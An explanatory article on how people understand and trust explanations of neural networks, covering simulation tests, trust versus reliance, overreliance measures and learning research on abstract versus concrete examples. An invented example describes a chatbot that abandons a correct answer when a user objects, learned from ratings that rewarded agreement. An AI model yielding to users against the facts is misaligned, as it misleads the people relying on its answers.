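# How people understand and trust explanations of neural network behaviour

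## What is an explanation of a neural network, and how can we tell whether it worked?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. People use neural networks to analyse medical scans, score loan applications and, in the case of large language models, answer questions in prose. An explanation of a network is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, meant to help a person understand what the network does or why it gave a particular output. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, cites a count in which only about a fifth of the projects that evaluate explanations involve human participants.

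People need explanations of a neural network even when the developer has every parameter on file. In a simple credit formula, each input variable, such as income, has one weight, so anybody can see that a higher income raises the score. A network passes its input through many layers of multiplication and addition, with steps in between that bend or cut off the results. The effect of one parameter depends on thousands or billions of others, and no single number represents a rule such as "refuse applicants with recent debts". The full calculation is too long for a person to follow or use, so every explanation leaves out nearly all of it, and experiments are needed to find out whether what remains helps anybody.

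### The kinds of explanation

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested several kinds of explanation on people. One of the networks it used, which predicts from a personal record whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, is a convenient example.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For example, schooling might score +0.3 and hours worked −0.1. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the scores. SHAP, the other standard method, measures how the output changes when each input variable is added to or removed from the calculation, and averages the changes over the possible combinations of variables.

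A rule states conditions under which the network will very probably give the same output, whatever the record's other values. An example shows another case for comparison. Hase and Bansal trained a network that classifies a record by its closeness to a small set of typical cases, and the nearest typical case serves as the explanation. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. To find one, they sampled altered versions of the record until some changed the prediction, then chose the one of these with the fewest edits.

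Someone can also test the network and record where it does well and where it fails. They might find that it is reliable for salaried workers but poor for the self-employed. Such a description does not cover how the network works.

People can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. The model generates this explanation by the same process as any other text. Although the explanation reads like a report of the computation behind the answer, nothing in that process forces the two to match.

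Displays of internals are meant to show that computation directly. Many of them rely on a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features (patterns that appear to stand for something), few of them active at once. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a network that classifies people by profession. For the class "dentist", the display showed the words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The reader still has to work out from those words what the pattern stands for.

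Researchers also call explanations local if they cover one output and global if they cover the model's behaviour over all inputs. Most of the attribution studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed used local scores.

### Concrete or general, story or not

An explanation of any of these kinds can also be concrete or general, and it may or may not tell a story. A concrete explanation describes a particular case with its specific details, while a general one covers many cases. A story describes a series of events in which one leads to the next. People often confuse being concrete with telling a story, because vivid stories are usually about one person on one day, while statistics usually cover thousands of people.

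An invented case shows how they differ. A user asks a chatbot whether 91 is a prime number. The chatbot correctly answers that it is not, since 7 times 13 is 91. The user disagrees, and the chatbot drops its answer. Each cell in the table below explains this behaviour, using made-up names, numbers and events.

| | Story | Not a story |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Dana was checking her son's homework and asked whether 91 is prime. The chatbot answered no. She wrote back that she was sure it was. The chatbot apologised for its mistake and told her that 91 is prime, and her son lost a mark. | Scores for the changed answer in this conversation: "I'm sure" 0.61, "prime" 0.12, "91" 0.04. |
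| General | During training, people marked the chatbot's answers. They tended to give higher marks to answers that agreed with them. Round after round, training strengthened agreement, and by its release the chatbot gave way to most objections. | When a user disagrees with a correct answer, the chatbot drops it in 60% of conversations. When a user only asks for a second check, it does so in 5%. |

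People tend to forget the cell for the general story. A general story has a beginning and an end, and it covers every conversation the chatbot will have.

Suppose that one group reads about Dana, another reads the two percentages, and the first group then predicts the chatbot better. The two texts differ in both properties, so the experiment can't show whether the particulars or the plot caused the improvement. A clean comparison changes one property and keeps the other fixed. The cells also contain different information. Dana's conversation doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, while the percentages don't show what a successful objection looks like.

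Studies of narrative explanation have applied the term "narrative" both to stories, which recount events, and to rationales written in prose. "I changed my answer because you raised a reasonable objection" is a rationale, with hardly any events in it. A finding about one kind of text may not hold for the other.

### Understanding, and how to test it

An explanation could help a person in at least three ways. It could improve their understanding by bringing their mental model (what they believe about how the system behaves) closer to the truth. It could also change how much they trust the system, or what they do with its answers. Experimenters increasingly distinguish these effects. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment that measured understanding, trust, task performance, reliance and appropriate reliance separately.

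The easy way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand. Rong and colleagues call the result subjective understanding and warn that it often differs from what people can show they know. That is one reason people's liking for an explanation is a poor measure of its worth.

The simulation test asks for a demonstration instead. In the original proposal of 2017 by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) quotes, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. The quantity of interest is the gain:

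gain = prediction accuracy with the explanation − prediction accuracy without it

A prediction counts as correct when it matches the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In a second form, called counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of that input.

Hase and Bansal ran both forms of the test with 32 undergraduates. In the first form, participants studied 16 inputs with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs again, this time with explanations, and made another round of predictions. On the income records, participants averaged about 71% before they saw any explanation. LIME's scores added 11 points across the two forms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points, so the true gain could be trivial or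 large. Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain may have come from studying the examples twice. But several other methods produced gains near zero, which suggests that the extra practice did not add much.

The more lasting contribution is a set of four controls. First, the experimenters tested participants on different inputs from the ones explained, because many explanations reveal the model's output (LIME's display includes the predicted probability). Second, they used as a baseline how well participants predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations, since examples alone teach people something. Third, they balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that participants could not score well by giving the true answer. Fourth, they required a prediction for every input, so that a narrow explanation could not look good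 merely because people skipped the inputs it did not cover. There is a case for instead letting people declare an output unpredictable and scoring an explanation's precision separately from its generality, as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) does.

*ConSim* (2025) leaves explanations out of the test phase, on the grounds that they would leak the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also computes a gain as the difference between two accuracies, but it provides explanations for the unseen inputs too, so the gain may partly reflect copying answers from the explanations.

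Both of those works use another model to do the predicting, which is far cheaper than hiring people, but gains measured this way are weak evidence about people. Poché and colleagues gave language models only a description of the task and the names of the possible classes, and the models still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half of the test inputs were ones the network had got wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the simulator has to match the network on at least 40% of its errors, and it did so without seeing any explanation. Adding explanations then changed little. When the experimenters replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", a dummy explanation that just named the predicted class beat every real method, because it revealed which label stood for which class.

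Even when an explanation clearly helps study participants predict a network's output, it may not help them judge whether that output is correct. A doctor may learn to predict perfectly that a network will call a certain kind of scan malignant and still have no idea whether the network is right.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is the belief that a system will help, in a situation where the person cannot be sure. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire and average the answers. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's output, and in its simplest form it is a rate:

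reliance = answers followed ÷ all answers given

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) traces the distinction between trust and reliance to research on how people work with machines. In the classic account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measures trust and behaviour separately because any step in this sequence can fail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes people who put little trust in a system but have to rely on it, and people who trust a system highly because it agrees with them. Some of the literature blurs the distinction by calling the rate at which people agree with a model "observed trust", although this rate measures reliance.

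An experiment with researchers at NASA shows how much the two can differ. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 scientists and engineers edited two drafts of about 300 words, written by a language model about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers and the other defended one of them against critics. While editing, participants could ask the model questions. For one draft, the interface linked the model's answers to passages in the papers, much as commercial tools do. For the other, participants used PaperTrail, which breaks both the answers and the papers into single claims, matches them, and marks the answer claims that lack support and the paper claims that the answer left out. PaperTrail explains the evidence behind an answer, not how the network works, but the problem of measurement is the same.

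After each task, participants rated their trust in the language model on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.22 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant drop (p = .015). Reliance was the share of the draft that survived:

reliance = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means that a person left the model's draft unchanged. The averages were 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = .313). People said they trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with citations, but they kept about as much of its text.

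That second result, a non-significant difference among 26 people, does not prove that behaviour stayed the same, and individual scores varied widely. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the surviving sentences were true, so someone who checks every claim and finds it sound scores the same as someone who never reads the draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that participants may have left text alone because they expected PaperTrail to flag anything that needed fixing. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure (they were advised to spend about twenty minutes on a task), and one reported depending on the AI more because of it. The analysis also excludes 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as gibberish responses and slow software.

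Trust can still be related to reliance. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Correlations vary a lot by chance in samples this small, so the contrast is suggestive at best. But a questionnaire whose scores correlate with behaviour under one interface and not another cannot safely replace observing what people do.

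### Why accuracy alone misleads

Whether reliance is good depends on whether the answer was right. Following a system when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. As rates:

overreliance = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

In an invented yes/no task, a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user sees each answer and makes the final decision. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

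| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Final accuracy | 68 + 10 = 78% | 76 + 4 = 80% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 15% | 5% |
| Gap between the two following rates | 85 − 50 = 35 points | 95 − 80 = 15 points |

The user now follows 92 of the model's 100 answers, up from 78, accepting 8 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. The user has become worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but accuracy has still risen because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. Accuracy is now 80%, which is what the model would score alone. Someone who looked only at final accuracy would therefore report a modest success.

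Writing p for the share of the model's answers that are right, the arithmetic for any yes/no task is:

final accuracy = p × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance)

In the example, explanations cut underreliance by 10 points and raised overreliance by 30, so they improve final accuracy only when p is above 75%. If the same user, with the same habits, gets a harder batch in which the model is right half the time, explanations lower final accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5%. An experiment on the easy batch would not have revealed this. Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is a poor assumption if some mistakes send sick patients home.

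The overall rate of reliance is no better as a measure by itself, because the same rate can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a system that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Final accuracy is 100% if the person rejects only the wrong answers, and 33.3% if they reject only right ones. As the person follows the system more often, this range narrows towards the system's own accuracy. In the invented task, a user who rejects 22 answers could reach 98% accuracy by choosing them well, while a user who rejects 8 can reach 88% at most.

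Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, both overall and case by case. Overall, a person should believe that a model is right 80% of the time if that is its record. Case by case, the person should trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. Trust can be calibrated overall without being calibrated case by case. For example, a user who follows 80% of this model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones matches its overall accuracy but can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and correctly accepts or rejects only 68% of them. Case-by-case calibration can be measured in behaviour by the gap between how often people follow the system when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) makes a comparison of this kind.

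Tests for excessive reliance can disagree for the same reason. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several, including whether people accept more answers than the system gets right, and whether they accept wrong answers more often than right ones. The user with explanations relies too much by the first test, accepting 92% of answers when only 80% are right, but not by the second, accepting 80% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between the loss from relying too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell which answers to rely on. These losses need different remedies, because telling people the model's accuracy might correct their overall level of reliance but cannot help them judge a particular answer.

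A user who agrees with a model has not necessarily followed it, because the user may have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred in such cases. Many experiments therefore record the user's first decision before showing the model's answer. Suppose the user with explanations at first disagreed with 30 of the model's answers, of which 17 were right and 13 wrong, and in the end still rejected 4 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. We can then calculate two more rates, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that the user corrected after right advice, here 13 of 17, or 76%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that the user kept despite wrong advice, here 4 of 13, or 31%.

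Asking people to record their own answer first makes an experiment less realistic, since people rarely do this outside laboratories. Researchers have also not settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance. About half judged people by their final decisions, and about half used the rates that also require a first decision. Definitions of overreliance vary too. The formula in their appendix divides the number of correct first decisions that the advice turned wrong by the number of all initial disagreements. The user with explanations scores 30% (9 out of 30) by that formula and 80% by the formula above, on the same task.

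## Which explanations do people prefer, and does preference track understanding?

Some philosophers argue that removing detail can improve an explanation. Alan Garfinkel (1981) gave the example of a car accident. "The car was going too fast" explains many accidents besides this one. Adding the colour of the driver's shirt would limit the explanation to accidents in which the driver wore that colour, without helping anybody prevent the next one. Michael Strevens (2007) argues that an explanation should contain only difference-makers, the facts without which the event would not have happened. This excludes even some real causes. The moon's gravity pulls slightly on a falling apple, but if the apple would take about two seconds to fall with or without the moon, the moon doesn't help explain why the fall took about two seconds.

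Other philosophers see abstraction as a loss. Peter Railton, also writing in 1981, accepted it as a fair compromise but still counted it as a departure from the full account. Garfinkel's argument is strong when the goal is to predict a neural network's behaviour, because the details of one decision are little help in predicting the next unless the reader can tell which details mattered.

### Readers like detail

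Ordinary readers, by contrast, seem to prefer detailed explanations. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, interpret six experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2017) as evidence of this preference. In the first two, with 61 people each, participants read a made-up newspaper report of a landslide or a poor strawberry harvest and rated three explanations on a slider from poor to excellent. For the landslide, the concrete explanation gave exact values: a slope of 37 degrees, soil particles 2/64 of an inch across and plants covering 13% of the hill. The abstract explanation mentioned a steep slope, fine particles and sparse vegetation. The third added irrelevant facts to the concrete one, such as the colour of the particles and whether the plants were edible.

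Participants rated the abstract explanation lowest for both events. They rated the concrete one about half a standard deviation higher (d = 0.47 for the landslide and 0.53 for the strawberries), and they preferred even the version padded with irrelevant facts (d = 0.30 and 0.40). Participants then judged how far each factor had caused the event. They rated "steep slope" and the other abstract factors at least as highly as the exact values, and they rated the irrelevant facts low. So they could tell what had caused the landslide, but they didn't use that knowledge when they rated the explanations. Numbers alone do not seem to explain the result. When Bechlivanidis and colleagues added ranges to the abstract versions, such as "low temperature (0–5 degrees Celsius)", the ratings stayed the same.

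Each of the other four experiments used twelve short everyday events and changed a single detail. In one event, Michael crashes his car after eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic.

| The concrete explanation against | Participants | Concrete | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary ("an excessive amount of alcohol") | 60 | 77.07 | 67.26 |
| The same text plus an irrelevant fact (he drank at Joe's bar) | 61 | 76.23 | 69.65 |
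| The same text plus an irrelevant fact, with new events | 44 | 74.66 | 73.71 |
| A summary, where the concrete term is obscure | 36 | 68.18 | 82.50 |

The third difference is not statistically significant (p = .747), so irrelevant facts lowered the ratings in one of the three experiments that included them, or one of four if the landslide and the strawberries are counted separately. The preference reverses in the last row, where the concrete explanation of a warehouse fire mentioned ethyl chloride and the abstract one mentioned a highly flammable material. Few people know that ethyl chloride burns easily, so the exact term made the cause harder to see.

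That reversal suggests people were rewarding extra information. Anyone who reads "eight vodka shots" can work out "too much alcohol", so the concrete version gave readers the difference-maker and some particulars as well. Readers often can't work out the general reason from the particulars in explanations of neural networks. If a bank tells an applicant that the network refused the loan because of a debt ratio of 0.43, the applicant may not know whether 0.43 is high, and would probably find "your debts are too large for your income" a better explanation.

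These experiments are also narrower than the word "abstract" suggests. Both versions explained the same single event, one precisely and one vaguely. None of the abstract explanations was a rule or a rate covering many cases, and Bechlivanidis and colleagues leave open how people would rate explanations of a regularity. Participants also didn't have to use the explanations for anything. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that the preference may depend on the reader's purpose. An insurance agent settling one claim wants the particulars, while a policy maker trying to reduce accidents needs information that applies to other cases. Someone trying to predict a model's behaviour also needs information that applies to other cases, but may well prefer explanations that give the particulars of one.

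Facts about the brain have a similar appeal. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) found that people judging explanations of behaviour valued neuroscience details even when the details explained nothing, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found the same. People may like explanations that draw on a more basic science. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest instead that people like detail of any sort, since the edible plants in their hillside story were at the same level as the rest of the story. A display of a network's internal activity is both detailed and lower-level, so in either case it could please people without explaining much.

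### What people want from an AI system's explanation

Blom and colleagues tested fuller and simpler explanations from a working AI system that uses logical rules rather than a neural network. The system can list every step of its reasoning, for instance about whether a ship is fishing illegally. They wrote three rules that remove one kind of information after another, and 123 people from the general public and five industry experts judged the resulting explanations. Once the low-level logical steps were removed, participants preferred the fuller versions. They rated a full explanation lower when it included common knowledge or background they did not need, and the experts needed less background than the public. Every item in these explanations had played a part in the system's reasoning, so people can dislike a detail even when it accurately reflects how the system reasoned.

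People may also accept longer explanations more readily. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada gave participants Japanese-language explanations for an AI's choice of route. Explanations of 300 and 1,000 characters raised acceptance more than 50-character ones, although an earlier experiment found no significant difference between 100 and 300 characters. Choosing a route was a subjective decision, so the extra acceptance can't be judged as good or bad reliance.

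*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on what consumers want from explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between two explanations of the same decision, a method market researchers use to compare products. The explanations differed in format, length (three or six reasons) and how specific the reasons were. For example, an explanation could attribute an advert to visits to "fashionata.com" or to an interest in fashion. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each property added to an explanation's appeal.

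In the first study, with 216 respondents, people moderately preferred general reasons for adverts and specific reasons for refused loans. Under the usual model for such choices, the estimates mean that an average respondent would, other things being equal, pick the general explanation of an advert about 59% of the time and the specific explanation of a loan decision about 66% of the time. A second study, with 960 respondents, covered only loans. People preferred specific reasons whether the bank had granted or refused the loan and whether the money was for a laptop or a house.

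Respondents mostly preferred six reasons to three. They liked counterfactual explanations least for adverts and granted loans, although many researchers favour this format. For refused loans, they liked the formats about equally, perhaps because it is then useful to know what would have changed the decision.

### Does psychological distance set the level of detail?

Ramon and colleagues had predicted the difference between adverts and loans from construal-level theory. Under this theory, people think concretely about things that are near and abstractly about things that are distant, whether in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Someone who sees an advert may be a long way from buying anything, while someone who has applied for a loan is already at the end of the process. If a message persuades best when its level of detail matches how the reader is thinking, general reasons should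 suit the advert and specific reasons should suit the loan.

The choices fitted the prediction, but adverts and loans differ in many other ways. A list of the websites somebody has visited might feel intrusive, for example. Ramon and colleagues say they cannot rule out other reasons for the choices. Their respondents also chose on behalf of an invented consumer, and the study did not measure whether any explanation improved understanding, trust or decisions.

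A large study has since cast serious doubt on the theory. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, published by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues in April 2026, tested 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Each took part in one of four experiments, which varied distance in time, distance in space, social distance or likelihood, and measured how abstractly people then thought.

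| Kind of distance | Effect in 2026 (d) | Effect in the original study (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Social | −0.27 | not a direct replication |
| Likelihood | 0.03 | not a direct replication |

A positive number means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts. The result for social distance was negative, but the more abstract answer options also differed in how pleasant they were. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.006. Three of the four effects are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the effect for time is less than a tenth of its original size.

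This doesn't change what the consumers chose, but it removes most of the reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, such as in explanations of medical scans or chatbot answers. A designer who wants to know how specific an explanation should be will have to test that for the decision in question.

Research that applies the theory to AI still measures impressions. Mahmud (2025), in *Bridging Minds and Machines*, proposes testing whether users find explanations more informative, useful and persuasive when the explanations match their way of thinking. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* applies the theory to interfaces for safety-critical work, where people have little time to read. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* comes closest to measuring behaviour. In its experiments, with 1,668 people in total, participants thought about artificial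 agents more in terms of how the agents act than why, and this affected whether participants complied with persuasive messages. Compliance can be overreliance, so the result does not support the idea that matching an explanation to the reader improves decisions.

### Feeling that one understands

Preference can be a poor guide to understanding because people are often poor at sensing when an explanation has taught them something. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and then to write out how the devices work. After trying, people lowered their ratings. This tendency to feel that we understand things in far more depth than we do is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

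Chromik and colleagues found that people who read feature attributions overestimated how much these had taught them about the model. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to charts that explain an AI system raised participants' ratings of their own understanding of the system and their trust in it, but fluent text that taught them nothing might have had the same effect.

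Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested understanding and ratings side by side. Their 200 participants, mostly without technical training, saw explanations of a model that predicts whether a person is at high risk of a disease. The models were a decision tree and a logistic regression, a weighted formula, both simple enough that every explanation was certain to be accurate. Any misunderstanding therefore came from the reader. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

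- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each input variable overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes as two input variables change
- a counterfactual explanation
- the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For instance, the bar chart shows that glucose matters most to the model, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk, since the bars don't indicate direction. Anyone who answered "true" to the statement that a higher body mass index would increase the risk had inferred something the chart doesn't show.

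When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual explanation and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, participants did badly with all four. The best result was 39%, with the counterfactual explanation, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

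Participants also found the map and the bar chart easiest to understand. Perceived ease was a fair guide here to whether they understood what was on the screen, but not to whether they noticed what was missing. With the bar chart and with the model itself, people who misread the open statement were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell.

Xuan and colleagues' data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the most comprehensible explanations are also the most misleading. The map and the bar chart led to more misreading than the counterfactual explanation, but neither was significantly worse than the plain model, which was also hard to follow. Making an explanation obscure therefore does not protect people from misreading it. The participants who understood the explanations best did not misread them more, although we might expect them to if there were a real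 trade-off. Part of the difference in misreading could also come from the questions, which had to be different for each kind of explanation.

Counterfactual explanations produced the fewest misreadings, even though people in one of the two studies often chose against them and people in the other found them difficult and lacking in detail. A company that selected its explanations by popularity would probably have dropped them.

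### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

People who understand an explanation may still make poor decisions with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared understanding with decision-making using pictures of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. Participants saw 24 plates. Half came with example-based explanations, which showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and half came with rule-based explanations, which listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

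In one experiment, a form of simulation test, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They saw the true fat content so that their own knowledge of nutrition would not matter. In a second experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about the fat content.

People trusted and preferred example-based explanations when they predicted what the AI would do, but rule-based ones when they made the decision themselves. The second task was closer to real use, and in it people recognised the AI's errors better with examples, even though they preferred rules. If the AI mistakes churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for instance, the explanation shows four pictures of fries, which makes the error easy to notice.

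The ratings may have changed because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation. Someone who only wants to know whether a meal is fatty can glance at the recommendation and skip the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point to research showing that people avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis. This is also a problem for simulation tests, because a person may learn a lot from an explanation in the laboratory but barely look at it at work.

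Buçinca and colleagues also cite a more worrying study, in which Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones that hid it. People trusted the model almost ten times as much with the misleading explanations. In the food experiments nobody tried to deceive the participants, yet they still rated the wrong explanation higher. Those experiments covered only one simulated system and one sort of decision, and a list of the ingredients on a single plate is a weak example of a rule, so the advantage of examples may not extend to other tasks.

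## What does research on human learning say about examples and general principles?

People in the food experiments used examples and rules to make sense of a machine, but psychologists have spent much longer studying how examples and rules teach people mathematics and science. One of their main measures of success is transfer, which means applying what one has learned from some cases to new and different ones. Anybody who studies a few of a network's outputs and then predicts others is attempting transfer. Transfer often fails. A National Academies book on teaching mentions men who were good at handicapping horse races but could not apply the skill to the stock market.

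Examples help people learn general ideas. Micallef and Newton (2022), in *The Use of Concrete Examples Enhances the Learning of Abstract Concepts*, repeated an earlier experiment in which people studied definitions of psychology concepts with or without concrete examples, and again found that the examples improved learning. Researchers disagree about what the examples should look like if learners are to apply the idea elsewhere.

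### Symbols or measuring cups

For *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math* (2008), Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler taught undergraduates an algebraic system with three elements, called a group of order 3. It works like adding the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and subtracting 3 whenever the total is 3 or more. Some students learned the system as a set of arbitrary symbols from an ancient civilisation. Others learned it by working out how much liquid is left over after combining measuring cups.

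| In numbers | With symbols | With cups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | flag and circle give circle | full cup and 1/3 leave 1/3 |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | circle and circle give diamond | 1/3 and 1/3 leave 2/3 |
| 2 + 2 = 1 | diamond and diamond give circle | 2/3 and 2/3 leave 1/3 |
| 1 + 2 = 0 | circle and diamond give flag | 1/3 and 2/3 leave a full cup |

Both groups read the rules, saw examples of them and took a multiple-choice test. The experimenters then presented the transfer test as a children's game from another country. Players point to objects such as a ladybug or a vase, and the winner has to point to the right final object. The experimenters told students that the game worked like the system they had just learned and showed them a few examples, but did not teach them its rules. The students then took another multiple-choice test.

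*The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (Trninic, Kapur and Sinha, 2019) summarises the scores from the central experiment. Students who had learned with symbols averaged 80% on the system they had studied and 76% on the game. Those who had learned with cups averaged 76% on the system and 44% on the game.

Ohio State University's press release *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) describes the other experiments. Giving students a second and third concrete example did not help, and neither did explaining how two of them were alike. When 20 students had to compare two concrete examples and write down the similarities, fewer than half did well on the game, and the rest scored no better than chance. Students who learned with the cups and then the symbols did worse than students who learned only with the symbols. Kaminski suggested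 that facts about containers may draw attention away from the mathematics.

The British Psychological Society quotes the team's conclusion that generic symbols "may be more effective than a series of 'good examples'". A *New York Times* column went further and told teachers to concentrate on abstract equations.

But both groups in this experiment read the same rules, and each practised on one version of the system. The versions differed in how much familiar content they had, so the experiment, like the landslide one, did not compare a case with a rule.

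### What the replications changed

The mathematics educator M. G. Jones objected in 2009 that the transfer test favoured the symbols. Cups of liquid are quantities, so students could solve the problems by adding and subtracting. Neither the symbols nor the objects in the game are quantities, so the game is another version of the symbol task. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler maintained in *Concrete Instantiations of Mathematics* (2009) that concreteness did affect transfer, since students who learned the concrete version failed even with a prompt and no delay. They also asked people to rate how similar the tasks were and found no significant differences, but those people had not learned the rules for combining the elements, so their ratings could not reflect deeper similarities.

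De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, tested the objection by adding a concrete transfer test. Belgian undergraduates learned with the original symbols or cups. Some then played the children's game, and others answered questions about portions of pizza, where the elements are quantities, as they are with the cups.

Trninic and colleagues suspected that the cups were also a poor teaching example. In this system 1 + 2 makes 0, but in the original materials 1/3 and 2/3 make a full cup, which encourages students to think that 1 + 2 makes 3. They replaced the full cup with an empty one. They also gave every task the same background story, a children's game from another country. In the original materials, the concrete versions had odd stories (in the pizza version, a cook burns part of every order), while the symbols had a more believable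 one about an archaeologist. Each of the 76 students, all at a Swiss university, took both kinds of transfer test, with containers of tennis balls as the quantities.

| Experiment | Learned with | Learning test | Transfer to arbitrary objects | Transfer to quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues, 2008 | Symbols | 80% | 76% | not tested |
| | Cups | 76% | 44% | not tested |
| De Bock and colleagues | Symbols | 71% and 64% | 75% | 73% |
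| | Cups | 77% and 76% | 50% | 84% |
| Trninic and colleagues | Symbols | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| | Cups | 95% | 73% | 95% |

(The Belgian experiment has two learning scores in each row because separate groups took the two transfer tests.)

The Belgian results confirm that learning with symbols leads to better transfer, but only to arbitrary objects. Students who learned with cups did better when they had to transfer to quantities. Those who learned with symbols did about equally well on both tests, while the scores of those who learned with cups depended heavily on the test. On these figures, symbols are the safer choice when a teacher doesn't know what the new cases will look like.

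In the Swiss experiment, the advantage of symbols on the children's game shrank from 32 points to 5, which was not statistically significant (p = .835). The students who learned with cups did far better on the learning test. They also scored slightly higher on the tennis-ball test, but that difference was no longer significant once Trninic and colleagues removed outliers. A final test used plain numbers in a system with five elements, where 4 + 2 = 1. The cups group scored 78% and the symbols group 70%, a difference that was significant only without the outliers. The 2020 journal version also reports that students with improved concrete examples did as well as or better than students with abstract ones.

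Trninic and colleagues changed the cup and the stories together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered, though they think it was the cup. The new stories also made the lesson with cups more like the transfer test, since both were now children's games. With 38 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for symbols, but a large general advantage should not disappear when the cup is emptied and the stories are changed.

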